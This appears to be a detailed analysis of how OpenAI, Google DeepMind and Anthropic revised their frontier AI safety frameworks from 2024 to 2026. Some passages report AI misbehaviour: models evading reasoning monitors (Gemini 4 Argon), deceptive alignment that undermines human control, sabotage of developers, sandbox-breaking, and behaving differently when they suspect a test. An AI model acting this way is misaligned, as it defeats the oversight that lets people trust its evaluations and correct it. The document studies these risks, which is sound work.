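OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. This explanation comes from experience and exposes a weakness in the old trigger, which could miss improvements that require little computation. But OpenAI did not report how often it was releasing models, how long a full round of tests took, or how well the automated tests agreed with the deep dives. A company that releases models faster than it can test them thoroughly could also slow its releases.

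An automated test could wrongly indicate that a dangerous model is safe. Suppose the automated tests miss one in ten dangerous models, and a deep dive would catch nine in ten of those. Using both every time would miss only one dangerous model in a hundred. If OpenAI runs a deep dive only after an automated warning, it still misses one in ten, because the models that the automated tests miss never get a deep dive. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, which should reduce this problem, but it set no interval for them.

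OpenAI gave up a fixed trigger for testing and described its methods in more detail. It did not replace a written duty to use human experts with automation, since Version 1 did not require expert studies before each release either. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had previously rushed tests to finish them before a release. He would have preferred a safety buffer to insisting that every test be completed in time, and he noted that OpenAI had also said more in 2023 about forecasting future abilities.

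### What the framework guarantees

Coggins and colleagues analysed what version 2 obliges OpenAI to do, using a method from the study of design that classifies whether an object demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. They applied it to the framework's rules for the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They also compared the risks OpenAI had chosen with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT.

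A study of the framework concluded that it does not guarantee any mitigation. The study found that the framework requests some evaluation in only three of 24 risk areas and demands it in none. It also found that the framework encourages the release of models with medium-level abilities and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. A separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

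Much of this was also true of version 1. It already allowed OpenAI to release medium-risk models, and both versions let OpenAI's leadership make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. Coggins and colleagues studied only version 2, so they cannot show that the revision weakened these protections. They base their claim that version 2 encourages medium-level releases largely on OpenAI's removal of the word "medium". They also argue that the framework cannot demand anything because it is only a PDF file, but that objection would apply to any voluntary policy.

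They described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a co-leader of the board's safety committee, based on a May 2024 announcement that was out of date. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that he was no longer a member, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a post on the EA Forum. Their broader point about his authority does not depend on this claim, because under version 2, the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision unless the board reverses it. Mowshowitz also thought the leadership could do what it wanted, but gave OpenAI credit for making this clear.

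The rules on outside audits are better evidence of a loosening. In version 1, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results. Under version 2, it seeks outside evaluation only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and the evaluation is available and feasible. The changelog omits this change too.

Stein-Perlman called the new wording weaker but more honest, because he believed OpenAI had ignored the old promise. OpenAI has not said whether it tried and failed to find suitable auditors, found audits unhelpful, or never commissioned one.

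## Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026: successive revisions of one framework

Google DeepMind published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework in 23 months and gave fewer reasons for its changes than Anthropic or OpenAI did for theirs. It is also harder to tell what the company gave up, because it started with plans rather than firm rules. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the current version in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

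### A first version made of plans

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) says the company was "aiming" to test its models at set intervals, and never uses the word "commit." It describes five levels of security, from ordinary industry practice to a system in which people generally cannot reach a model's weights, and four levels of deployment safeguards, but does not link any of these levels to a threshold. If a model could help amateurs develop biological weapons, Google DeepMind planned to have "appropriate" safeguards, but did not specify which level that meant.

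Within days, critics objected that the company had described how it would test models but had not committed to any safety practice, though they found the testing plans reasonable. Nine months later, Stein-Perlman still found version 2 "not very commitment-y".

The four versions compare as follows. "Looser" and "tighter" describe the wording, even where the earlier wording stated only an aim.

| Subject | Version | Rule or plan | Change | Stated reason |
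|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1.0 | Aim to test every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | | |
| | 2.0 | Test "regularly", and when abilities jump | Looser | None |
| | 3.0 | Assess before the first external release, and again after material gains | Clearer | To describe the process in more detail |
| | 3.1 | Reassess only if the gains could undermine the earlier case for safety | Looser | None |
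| Thresholds | 1.0 | Seven, for autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research | | |
| | 2.0 | Five for misuse and two for deceptive alignment | Mixed | Updated threat models |
| | 3.0 | Manipulation added; misalignment levels only illustrative | Mixed | To focus on the most critical threats |
| | 3.1 | Two lower, "tracked" levels | Mostly tighter | To spot less extreme risks sooner |
| Security | 1.0 | Five levels, with no link to thresholds | | |
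| | 2.0 | A recommended level for each misuse threshold | Tighter | To strengthen security |
| | 3.0 | Same levels, but matching other developers can be enough | Looser | None |
| | 3.1 | Higher level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Tighter | To stop insiders and non-state attackers |
| Before deployment | 1.0 | Appropriate safeguards; if they are not ready, a hold or extra protocols | | |
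| | 2.0 | Approved safety case before general release; a hold is optional | Mixed | None |
| | 3.0 | Approved safety case before any external release and some internal uses; no mention of a hold | Mixed | Internal use can also be dangerous |
| | 3.1 | Risk review at tracked levels too; some small releases may skip the capability assessment | Mixed | None for the exception |

### What happened to the test intervals

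After less than nine months, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced both numbers with an intention to test the company's most powerful models "regularly". The company has not restored either number. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its fourfold trigger when it relaxed its other testing rules.

Version 2 came out in February 2025, about when Google DeepMind had planned to have version 1 working. The company may therefore have had little experience of testing on the sixfold schedule, and version 2 reports no problem with it. If a model's effective compute grew tenfold over eight months, the original plan would call for a test before the growth was complete, but under version 2 the company could test once at the end and describe that as regular testing.

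Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) ties risk assessments to events instead. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. This rule is easier to check than "regularly", because an outsider can see when a model comes out and ask for the assessment. It also covers improvements that need little extra training. But a model that Google uses only internally may go for months without triggering a full assessment. The company says it carries out parts of the assessment throughout development, but gives no schedule.

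Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) adds a second condition for reassessing a later version of a model. The model must have improved, and the company must also believe the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. If a new version solves 30% more programming problems but staff think it is still far from every threshold, they no longer have to repeat the assessment. This may change little in practice, since version 3.0 already let them skip steps if an earlier assessment was still appropriate. Version 3.1 is also more definite about the preliminary check, which the company runs on various copies of a model after a round of post-training.

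The warning tests also became less fixed. In version 1, Google DeepMind planned to give its tests a specific "pass" condition that would trigger a response. In version 3.1, the warning can rest partly on expert judgement. If a model triggers the warning but the company considers the risk acceptable and the danger distant, its response may include changing the threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was too low, but Anthropic's first policy allowed such a change only with a pause in training and board approval.

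### Which abilities count

In version 2, Google DeepMind extended its biology category to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it dropped two original thresholds, one for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves, and one for models that could significantly help experts with at least a PhD to develop new biological threats. The new weapons threshold covered only help for a "low-resourced actor", so a model useful mainly to well-equipped specialists might not reach it. Version 3.0 extended the threshold to actors with medium resources. The company said it had updated its threat models, but did not explain either removal in the main text.

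Version 2 also introduced provisions on deceptive alignment, which Google DeepMind defined as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described such deceptive models as a theoretical problem. The provisions had two levels:

- At Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of control. The proposed safeguard was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning.
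- At Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, the company cannot rule out that loss of control even with monitoring. It had no safeguard to propose and said it was researching the problem.

To show that a model was safe, a developer would argue either that it could not substantially undermine human control or that the monitor would catch it. The developer would test the monitor in a "control evaluation", in which a red team tries to defeat it. Stein-Perlman welcomed this part of the revision.

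In version 3.0, the company called both levels illustrative and set no conditions for accepting their risk. It dealt with misalignment partly through its AI research thresholds instead. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that models at those thresholds might act harmfully without anyone directing them, and that developers would probably use them to build further AI systems.

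The AI research threshold became vaguer, although Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. In version 1, the example was a model that makes algorithms improve three times as fast. In version 2, it was AI progress at twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number or specific baseline period. The company also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used", so a model that could double the pace of research no longer crosses the threshold until someone has used it to do so. The threshold therefore no longer triggers action before the acceleration happens.

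### The manipulation threshold

Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. A model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind called the threshold exploratory and did not list the situations. According to Flynn and colleagues, the threshold builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people.

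The company recommended only modest security for such models because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. It still planned to test for the ability before release. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devoted about eleven pages to assessing a new model against this threshold, more than to the corresponding assessments for weapons and cyberattacks combined. The length of the assessment doesn't establish its quality, but a developer can evidently do more than wait for misuse to appear.

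### Tracked Capability Levels

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels below its critical ones, for abilities that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm. When a model reaches a tracked level, the company assesses the remaining risk and applies proportionate safeguards. It does not have to write a safety case, the documented argument it requires at critical levels.

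The tracked level for weapons covers the same low- to medium-resourced actors as the critical level and differs only in how much harm they could do. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a member of the GovAI team in a personal capacity, praised the earlier trigger but objected that the company did not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. A reader cannot tell, for example, whether an attack that killed 50 people would count as significant or severe.

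The other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, and its definition is almost identical to that of the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. On balance the new level is stricter, although the company now classes the ability as a risk of significant rather than severe harm. The old level had become purely illustrative, whereas a model that reaches the new one must undergo periodic risk assessments that cover dangerous internal uses. The GovAI team member considered it arguably the most important tracked level and wanted to know which tests would show that a model had reached it.

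The framework no longer includes Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, a separate threshold for models that monitoring cannot contain, although such models may be getting closer. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that Argon could often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when it had an incentive to, though its performance on hard tasks fell somewhat. Evading one monitor in a test is much less than undermining human control, so Argon might not have reached the old level.

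### Security and the behaviour of other developers

Google DeepMind first linked security to thresholds in version 2, using the numbered levels in RAND's report on securing model weights. That version recommended level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that fully automate it. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called these "stronger security protocols", but Stein-Perlman called the recommended levels low.

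Both descriptions are defensible. Version 1 recommended no particular level for any threshold, so any recommendation was an advance. But in version 1, the company had equated every step above ordinary industry practice with roughly RAND's level 3 or higher. If it had attached even the lowest of those steps to the biology thresholds, level 2 would have been a reduction. (RAND had not yet published its report, so the numbering may have changed.)

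Since version 2, the company has also written that its security recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". This claim concerns their usefulness and does not make Google's own compliance conditional. The wording for level 4 comes closer to a condition, because the company stresses that the whole field must adopt that level of security.

Since version 3.0, the framework has allowed Google to accept security below the recommended level if it matches what other developers apply to models with similar abilities. For example, if a rival applied only level 2 security to a model that could replace whole research teams, Google could cite the rival to justify level 2 for its own similar model, even though Google recommends level 4.

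The company also changed its example of when it might lower a recommendation. Version 2 described a model no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, the available models only need to have weaker security, whether or not they have caused harm. Version 3.0 also added a similar allowance for releases, on the grounds that a new model adds little risk if equally capable ones have few safeguards. Anthropic's first policy had ruled out such comparisons.

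The company's claim that acting alone achieves little is partly true. If ten developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 65%. If one developer cuts its risk to 2%, that chance falls only to about 62%. With two developers, however, the same improvement reduces it from 19% to about 12%. Few companies can build the most capable models, so one company's security may matter more than the framework suggests.

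In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised its recommended security level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing. Possible measures include background checks, a dedicated team for insider risk and a round-the-clock response to incidents. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its protection against insiders eleven months earlier. Google DeepMind stated the purpose of the new level but cited no incident or test as a reason for it, and its explanations for each threshold are almost the same as for level 2. The exception for matching other developers remains.

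### From holding a model back to approving a safety case

In version 1, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would" put deployment or development on hold, or use additional protocols such as more precise tests, if a model triggered the warning tests before suitable safeguards were ready. In version 2, a response plan "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a hold.

The company may still have a duty to stop under the newer text. Version 3.0 lists conditions under which a model at a critical level is safe enough for further development or deployment, which implies that the company should stop if the model meets none of them. But it introduces the conditions with "for example", which leaves room for others. Version 3.1 makes the list firmer by removing those words.

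Meanwhile, the safety case requirement expanded. Version 2 required a safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a misuse threshold. Version 3.0 required one before any external release and, for models that had reached the AI research thresholds, before large-scale internal use. Version 3.1 changed "large-scale" internal use to "high-risk" use, such as automating AI research, which can include small but dangerous projects and exclude large harmless ones. A footnote also lets the company skip the capability assessment for low-risk external releases, such as access for a few trusted testers, if it judges that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level.

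It has become less clear who makes these decisions. Version 2 named three internal councils that might approve a response plan. Version 3.0 refers to "the appropriate governance function", and the new governance section in version 3.1 names no one either. The GovAI team member noted that a reader cannot tell who can block a deployment or what happens if internal teams disagree.

### Changelogs without lessons

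The "Past Updates and Changes" section of version 3.0 lists only "Version 2.0 (4 February 2025)" and "Version 1.0 (17 May 2024)". The corresponding section in version 3.1 is the first to describe any changes. Three of its six entries are "Included more detail on our risk management process", "Included description of our internal governance structure" and "Introduced a glossary". Another mentions more than one new tracked level for weapons, but, as Rijo pointed out, the document defines only one.

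The list leaves out the second condition for reassessment, the exception for low-risk releases and the removal of Instrumental Reasoning Level 2. It also omits that the company now promises to review the framework at least once a year, where it had promised to update it. That is reasonable if a review finds nothing to change. The list also leaves out the removal of "for example", which makes the framework stricter, so the omissions do not all favour the company.

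Flynn and colleagues wrote that version 3.0 incorporated "lessons learned from implementing previous versions", but they did not name any. Anthropic's account of a three-day delay was thin, but critics could at least examine it. Google DeepMind could have published a similar account of how often it had tested its models, how many warnings the tests had triggered and which rules had caused trouble.

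The company announced version 3.1 only in a short addition to the September 2025 post, where it did not attribute the change to experience. Some of the revision may have had a legal purpose, since the GovAI team member thought the clearer process helped show how Google meets some of its regulatory obligations.

### Loosening a tentative text

A published plan is useful even if it isn't binding. With the sixfold interval in version 1, outsiders could ask whether the company had tested on time, and a missed test would have needed an explanation. The later wording, "regularly", is too vague for them to check. Counting only broken promises misses this loss, because version 1 contained so few promises that almost none have been broken. By that standard, the framework has mostly improved.

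Looking only at the direction of change also favors developers that started with weak frameworks. Suppose one company cuts its firm rules from ten to seven while another goes from one to three. The first has loosened its framework but still has more than twice as many firm rules as the second. A fair comparison should therefore consider how much each framework requires now as well as how it has changed.

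A company can also act more strictly than its framework requires. In October 2026, Google reported that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth, and said it had added safeguards in response. Its 217-page report includes independent outside testing, which the framework leaves to the company's discretion, and new assessments of automated AI research and loss of control. Mowshowitz thought the three main developers' practical decisions had been reasonable so far, but complained that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

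That complaint applies to one of the report's main findings, that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google decides how much acceleration is significant under version 3.1, whereas readers could have compared its estimate with version 2's example of a doubling since 2020–2024.

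## Anthropic, 2026: capability thresholds that tests could not settle

Anthropic has explained in more detail than Google DeepMind why its thresholds were hard to apply. When it released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", in which test results no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low but do not support a strong one that it is high.

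This is the best documented of the lessons the three developers cite, but it is narrower than it first appears, because the uncertainty did not stop the old policy from producing a decision. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, the policy required it to act as though the model had. Anthropic did so in May 2025 and found the ASL-3 safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost.

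Anthropic says the thresholds failed at another of their purposes, persuading governments and other developers to act. When tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, a cautious company has good reason to add safeguards, but that uncertainty is a weak argument for new laws.

Ambiguous test results could matter more at higher capability levels, where Anthropic feared that no company could provide the necessary safeguards alone. A precautionary rule might then stop development because of evidence that nobody can interpret. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause and introduced Risk Reports, but kept a list of capability thresholds. It revised two of those thresholds between April and July.

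### Why quick biology tests stopped giving answers

Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly and easily. These tests are useful while models fail them, because a model that cannot explain a laboratory method can hardly guide someone through it. But passing mainly shows that a model has the knowledge, and making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

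Suppose, to use invented figures, that one model in five is dangerous and that dangerous models pass a test 99% of the time. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 71%. Once 95% of harmless models pass the same unchanged test, a pass raises the probability only to about 21%, so the test is nearly useless.

Harder questions would help for a while, but they would still mostly measure knowledge. Researchers have to watch people attempt laboratory work with and without a model to measure practical help. Anthropic wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", in which participants handle real biological materials. The results remained ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

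### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that illustrates both problems. Some of the 153 novices in the trial could use mid-2025 language models, while the others relied on the internet. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without one. If the groups were about equal in size, four people with a model and five without one completed the sequence.

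The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a model slightly reducing novices' chance of success or more than doubling it.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect. If the models had enabled half the novices to finish the sequence, the result would have been obvious. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect that still mattered. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if a model raises completion from 6.6% to about 22%, so it would probably have missed a doubling.

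The trial also could not settle whether a model had crossed Anthropic's weapons threshold, because the company has not said whether a 1.4-fold improvement would count as significant help under that threshold. Nor did the trial measure how much a model would help a trained biologist. If an older model had helped a great deal, a stronger one probably would too, but a weak result for the older model is little evidence about later ones. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the time the trial appeared.

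This is probably the trial that Anthropic cited, though in its post Anthropic does not name the trial it supported. The timing matches, and so does the description of an extensive laboratory study with ambiguous results.

The trial supports Anthropic's complaint about slow studies with figures that outsiders can examine, but it does not show that such studies are futile. A larger trial could narrow the interval, and a permanent programme could add each new model as it came out without recruiting and training a new team every time. Both would be expensive, but Anthropic did not publish a cost or explain why it had ruled them out.

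### Whether a model could replace a junior researcher

The same difficulty arose with AI research. Version 2.2 of the policy was still in force when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the company had to decide whether either model had reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced its determination that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", a problem it had already noted in the system card for Opus 4.5. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

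The judgement was subjective because the tests left out some of a researcher's job. A junior researcher may spend months on a project, notice that an early result looks wrong, ask a colleague about it and change direction. A model could complete every programming task in a test and still be unable to do this. If a model passes the tests, someone has to judge how much of the job the tests leave out, and the people who know the job best work for the developer.

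Anthropic responded by reducing the effect of getting this judgement wrong. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 along with its determination about the threshold. Such a report covers much of the same ground as the affirmative case about misaligned goals that AI R&D-4 would have required.

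This was a sensible way to learn from experience. Anthropic found that it could not measure a threshold well, said so, and applied something close to the required safeguard anyway.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the threshold for a model that can replace an entry-level researcher, and with it the early warning about automated research. The nearest threshold in Version 3.0 concerns models that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Version 3.0 kept the duty to analyse misalignment through a separate threshold for models with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage, a danger Anthropic promised to discuss in its Risk Reports.

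Anthropic seems to have recognised the gap, since it wrote that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards. That sentence was still in version 3.4, and Anthropic had not added any such thresholds.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, repeated another writer's argument that it is a sign voluntary self-governance is failing if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause. Anthropic partly agrees, since it too would prefer third parties to judge.

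### April: doubled progress, not doubled productivity

In version 3.0, a model crossed the remaining AI research threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers told Anthropic that this was unclear. The wording could mean that AI doubled either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of researchers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) used the first meaning and gave an example. If developers use three times as much computation and make their algorithms three times as efficient in a normal year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. To double the rate of progress, developers must achieve that growth in one year.

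The two meanings differ greatly. If AI tools doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would improve ninefold in a year. With computation still growing threefold, effective compute would grow 3 × 9 = 27-fold, which is only one and a half years of normal progress. Reaching 81-fold with the same growth in computation would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve even less than 27-fold growth because, as Anthropic points out, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its pace.

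Anthropic therefore chose the definition that is harder to meet. It may have intended this all along, since version 3.0 referred to "progress" rather than productivity. But its two descriptions of the edit do not quite match. Anthropic wrote on its updates page that neither of the version's two main changes significantly altered the policy's substance, but it wrote in the changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent.

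The changelog is more accurate. Version 3.0 compared progress with a fixed historical period, while version 3.1 compares it with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. Nobody can observe that rate, so Anthropic has to estimate it.

Version 3.1 also added a second way to cross the threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defined as within a factor of five. The company also now counts a doubling in the pace of progress that it expects, as well as one it has observed.

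Raising the threshold also postpones two other duties in the policy, because a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable". If Anthropic heavily redacts a Risk Report about a highly capable model, it must have an outside expert review the full text. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

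### July: steady progress does not count

Three months later, Anthropic revised the same threshold again. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant or slows.

| Version | Progress must be double | If the trend continues, greater acceleration |
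|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | The 2018–2024 rate | Not mentioned |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | "Could" follow |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate observed without such contributions | "Seems likely" to follow |

Anthropic counts a rate as sustained if it lasts for at least three generations of models. Suppose the fastest such rate was 9-fold a year, and a shortage of chips then slows the whole field. The table below shows what would happen under each version:

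| Growth expected without AI contributions | Actual growth | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 9-fold | Doubled, because 3 × 3 = 9 | Not doubled, because the record is already 9-fold |
| 5-fold a year | 25-fold | Doubled, because 5 × 5 = 25 | Not doubled, because this would take 81-fold growth |
| 9-fold a year | 81-fold | Doubled | Doubled |

In the first row, AI accounts for half of all progress, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. If the gains from AI only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at the same pace.

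This is reasonable if the main danger is speed, because governments and safety researchers would have as much time as before. But Anthropic also attaches safeguards to this threshold because AI systems might by then do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. A company that gets half its progress from AI may already face that danger, even if overall progress is steady. Progress would also accelerate quickly if chips became plentiful again, and the stricter safeguards might not be ready.

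Excluding the case in the second row is harder to defend. Progress in that case is almost one and a half times as fast as the previous record, and AI is responsible for the increase. Anthropic's stated reason applies to constant or slowing progress, but the new text also excludes this acceleration. Anthropic could have solved the problem it described by requiring progress to be twice as fast as expected without AI and faster than the previous record. It didn't need to require double the previous record as well.

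Both July changes loosen the framework by making the threshold harder to cross. Any model that meets both conditions also meets the first, so adding the second can never trigger the safeguards earlier. Replacing "could" with "seems likely" has a similar effect. Anthropic was open about its reason, which was that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### A new definition for novel weapons

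Between these two revisions, Anthropic rewrote CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 covers the development of novel weapons, while the lower threshold, CB-1, covers help for people with basic technical backgrounds. The rewrite came in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026, and the changelog for version 3.4 lists no further change to CB-2.

| | Before version 3.3 | Since version 3.3 |
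|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significant help | Can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| User | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Comparison | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

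The changes make the threshold stricter in one way and looser in another. It now covers weapons that could cause as much harm as COVID-19 but not far more. However, a model must do more to meet it. Suppose a model cuts a team's design work from three years to one, but the team still has to recruit a leading virologist for the last step. The old text would probably count this as significant help, but the model would not meet the new threshold because it has not replaced the specialist.

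In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the change. The new definition is clearer than "significant help" because it lets evaluators compare the model with leading specialists, for example by giving both the same design problems.

The timing of the change invites suspicion. Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. That judgment fits the new wording, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a scarce specialist. It is hard to reconcile with the old wording, under which significant help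 met the threshold if the potential harm was great enough.

Anthropic appears to have applied the new definition to Mythos 5. The result might have been different under the old one, though the harm might not have reached the old level of "far beyond" COVID-19. Anthropic could settle this by publishing an assessment of Mythos 5 against both definitions. It could also say what its staff knew about the model's biological abilities when they proposed the new wording.

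Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the new definition. Anthropic judged that this model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold for functionally replacing rare expert talent" but held the judgement "with some uncertainty", so the better wording had not ended the ambiguity. After the next release, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that such decisions still depended on impressions and asked what test score would ever trigger CB-2.

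Anthropic had less to gain from moving this threshold than critics might suppose. If a model crosses CB-2, the company promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to write policy recommendations for governments. It includes much stronger security only in its non-binding recommendations for the industry. The public Fable models were also already broadly restricted, with filters that block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Declaring CB-2 crossed would have been awkward for Anthropic, but it might not have changed the public product much.

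### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock market listing prospectus that it had met the AI research threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because version 3.4 allows Anthropic to count progress it expects.

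The announcement is strong evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic kept changing the threshold so that it would never have to declare it met. The company declared it met only four months after making it harder to reach, and just before it started selling shares to the public. It also applied the "observe or expect" wording from version 3.1 cautiously, without waiting for proof that might arrive too late. In the same prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

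But the July revision may have delayed the announcement. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR read the full report and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

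With Anthropic's example of 9-fold normal growth, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to about 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold for a full doubling. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. An exact number therefore still leaves the zone of ambiguity, and small choices about the baseline can decide the result. For example, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025. If that pace lasted for three generations of models, it could become the baseline that later progress has to double.

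Anthropic could have avoided some of this difficulty by setting an earlier threshold, such as a factor of 1.5, with lighter duties such as an outside review. METR reviewed the AI research section of the August report before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, so one important check was already taking place. Readers still can't assess the November decision themselves, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing some material, including the company's forecasts for future models. In the filing, Anthropic also does not identify the models or say how much acceleration it expects.

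Better forecasts would not solve the problem of models suspecting that they are being tested. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Such suspicion affects tests of whether a model would sabotage its developer more than tests of what it knows, so it weakens the kind of evidence that Anthropic began to collect in its sabotage reports when its capability tests became inconclusive.

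Version 3.4 still appeared to be in force in mid-November, when the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August Risk Report. Another revision may follow, since the prospectus discusses possible policy updates "to keep humans in control of frontier model development" (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

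## Anthropic, February 2026: the end of the unconditional promise to pause

Anthropic's thresholds mattered because the company had promised to pause if a model crossed one before the safeguards were ready. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic repeated its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now has to delay a model in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing.

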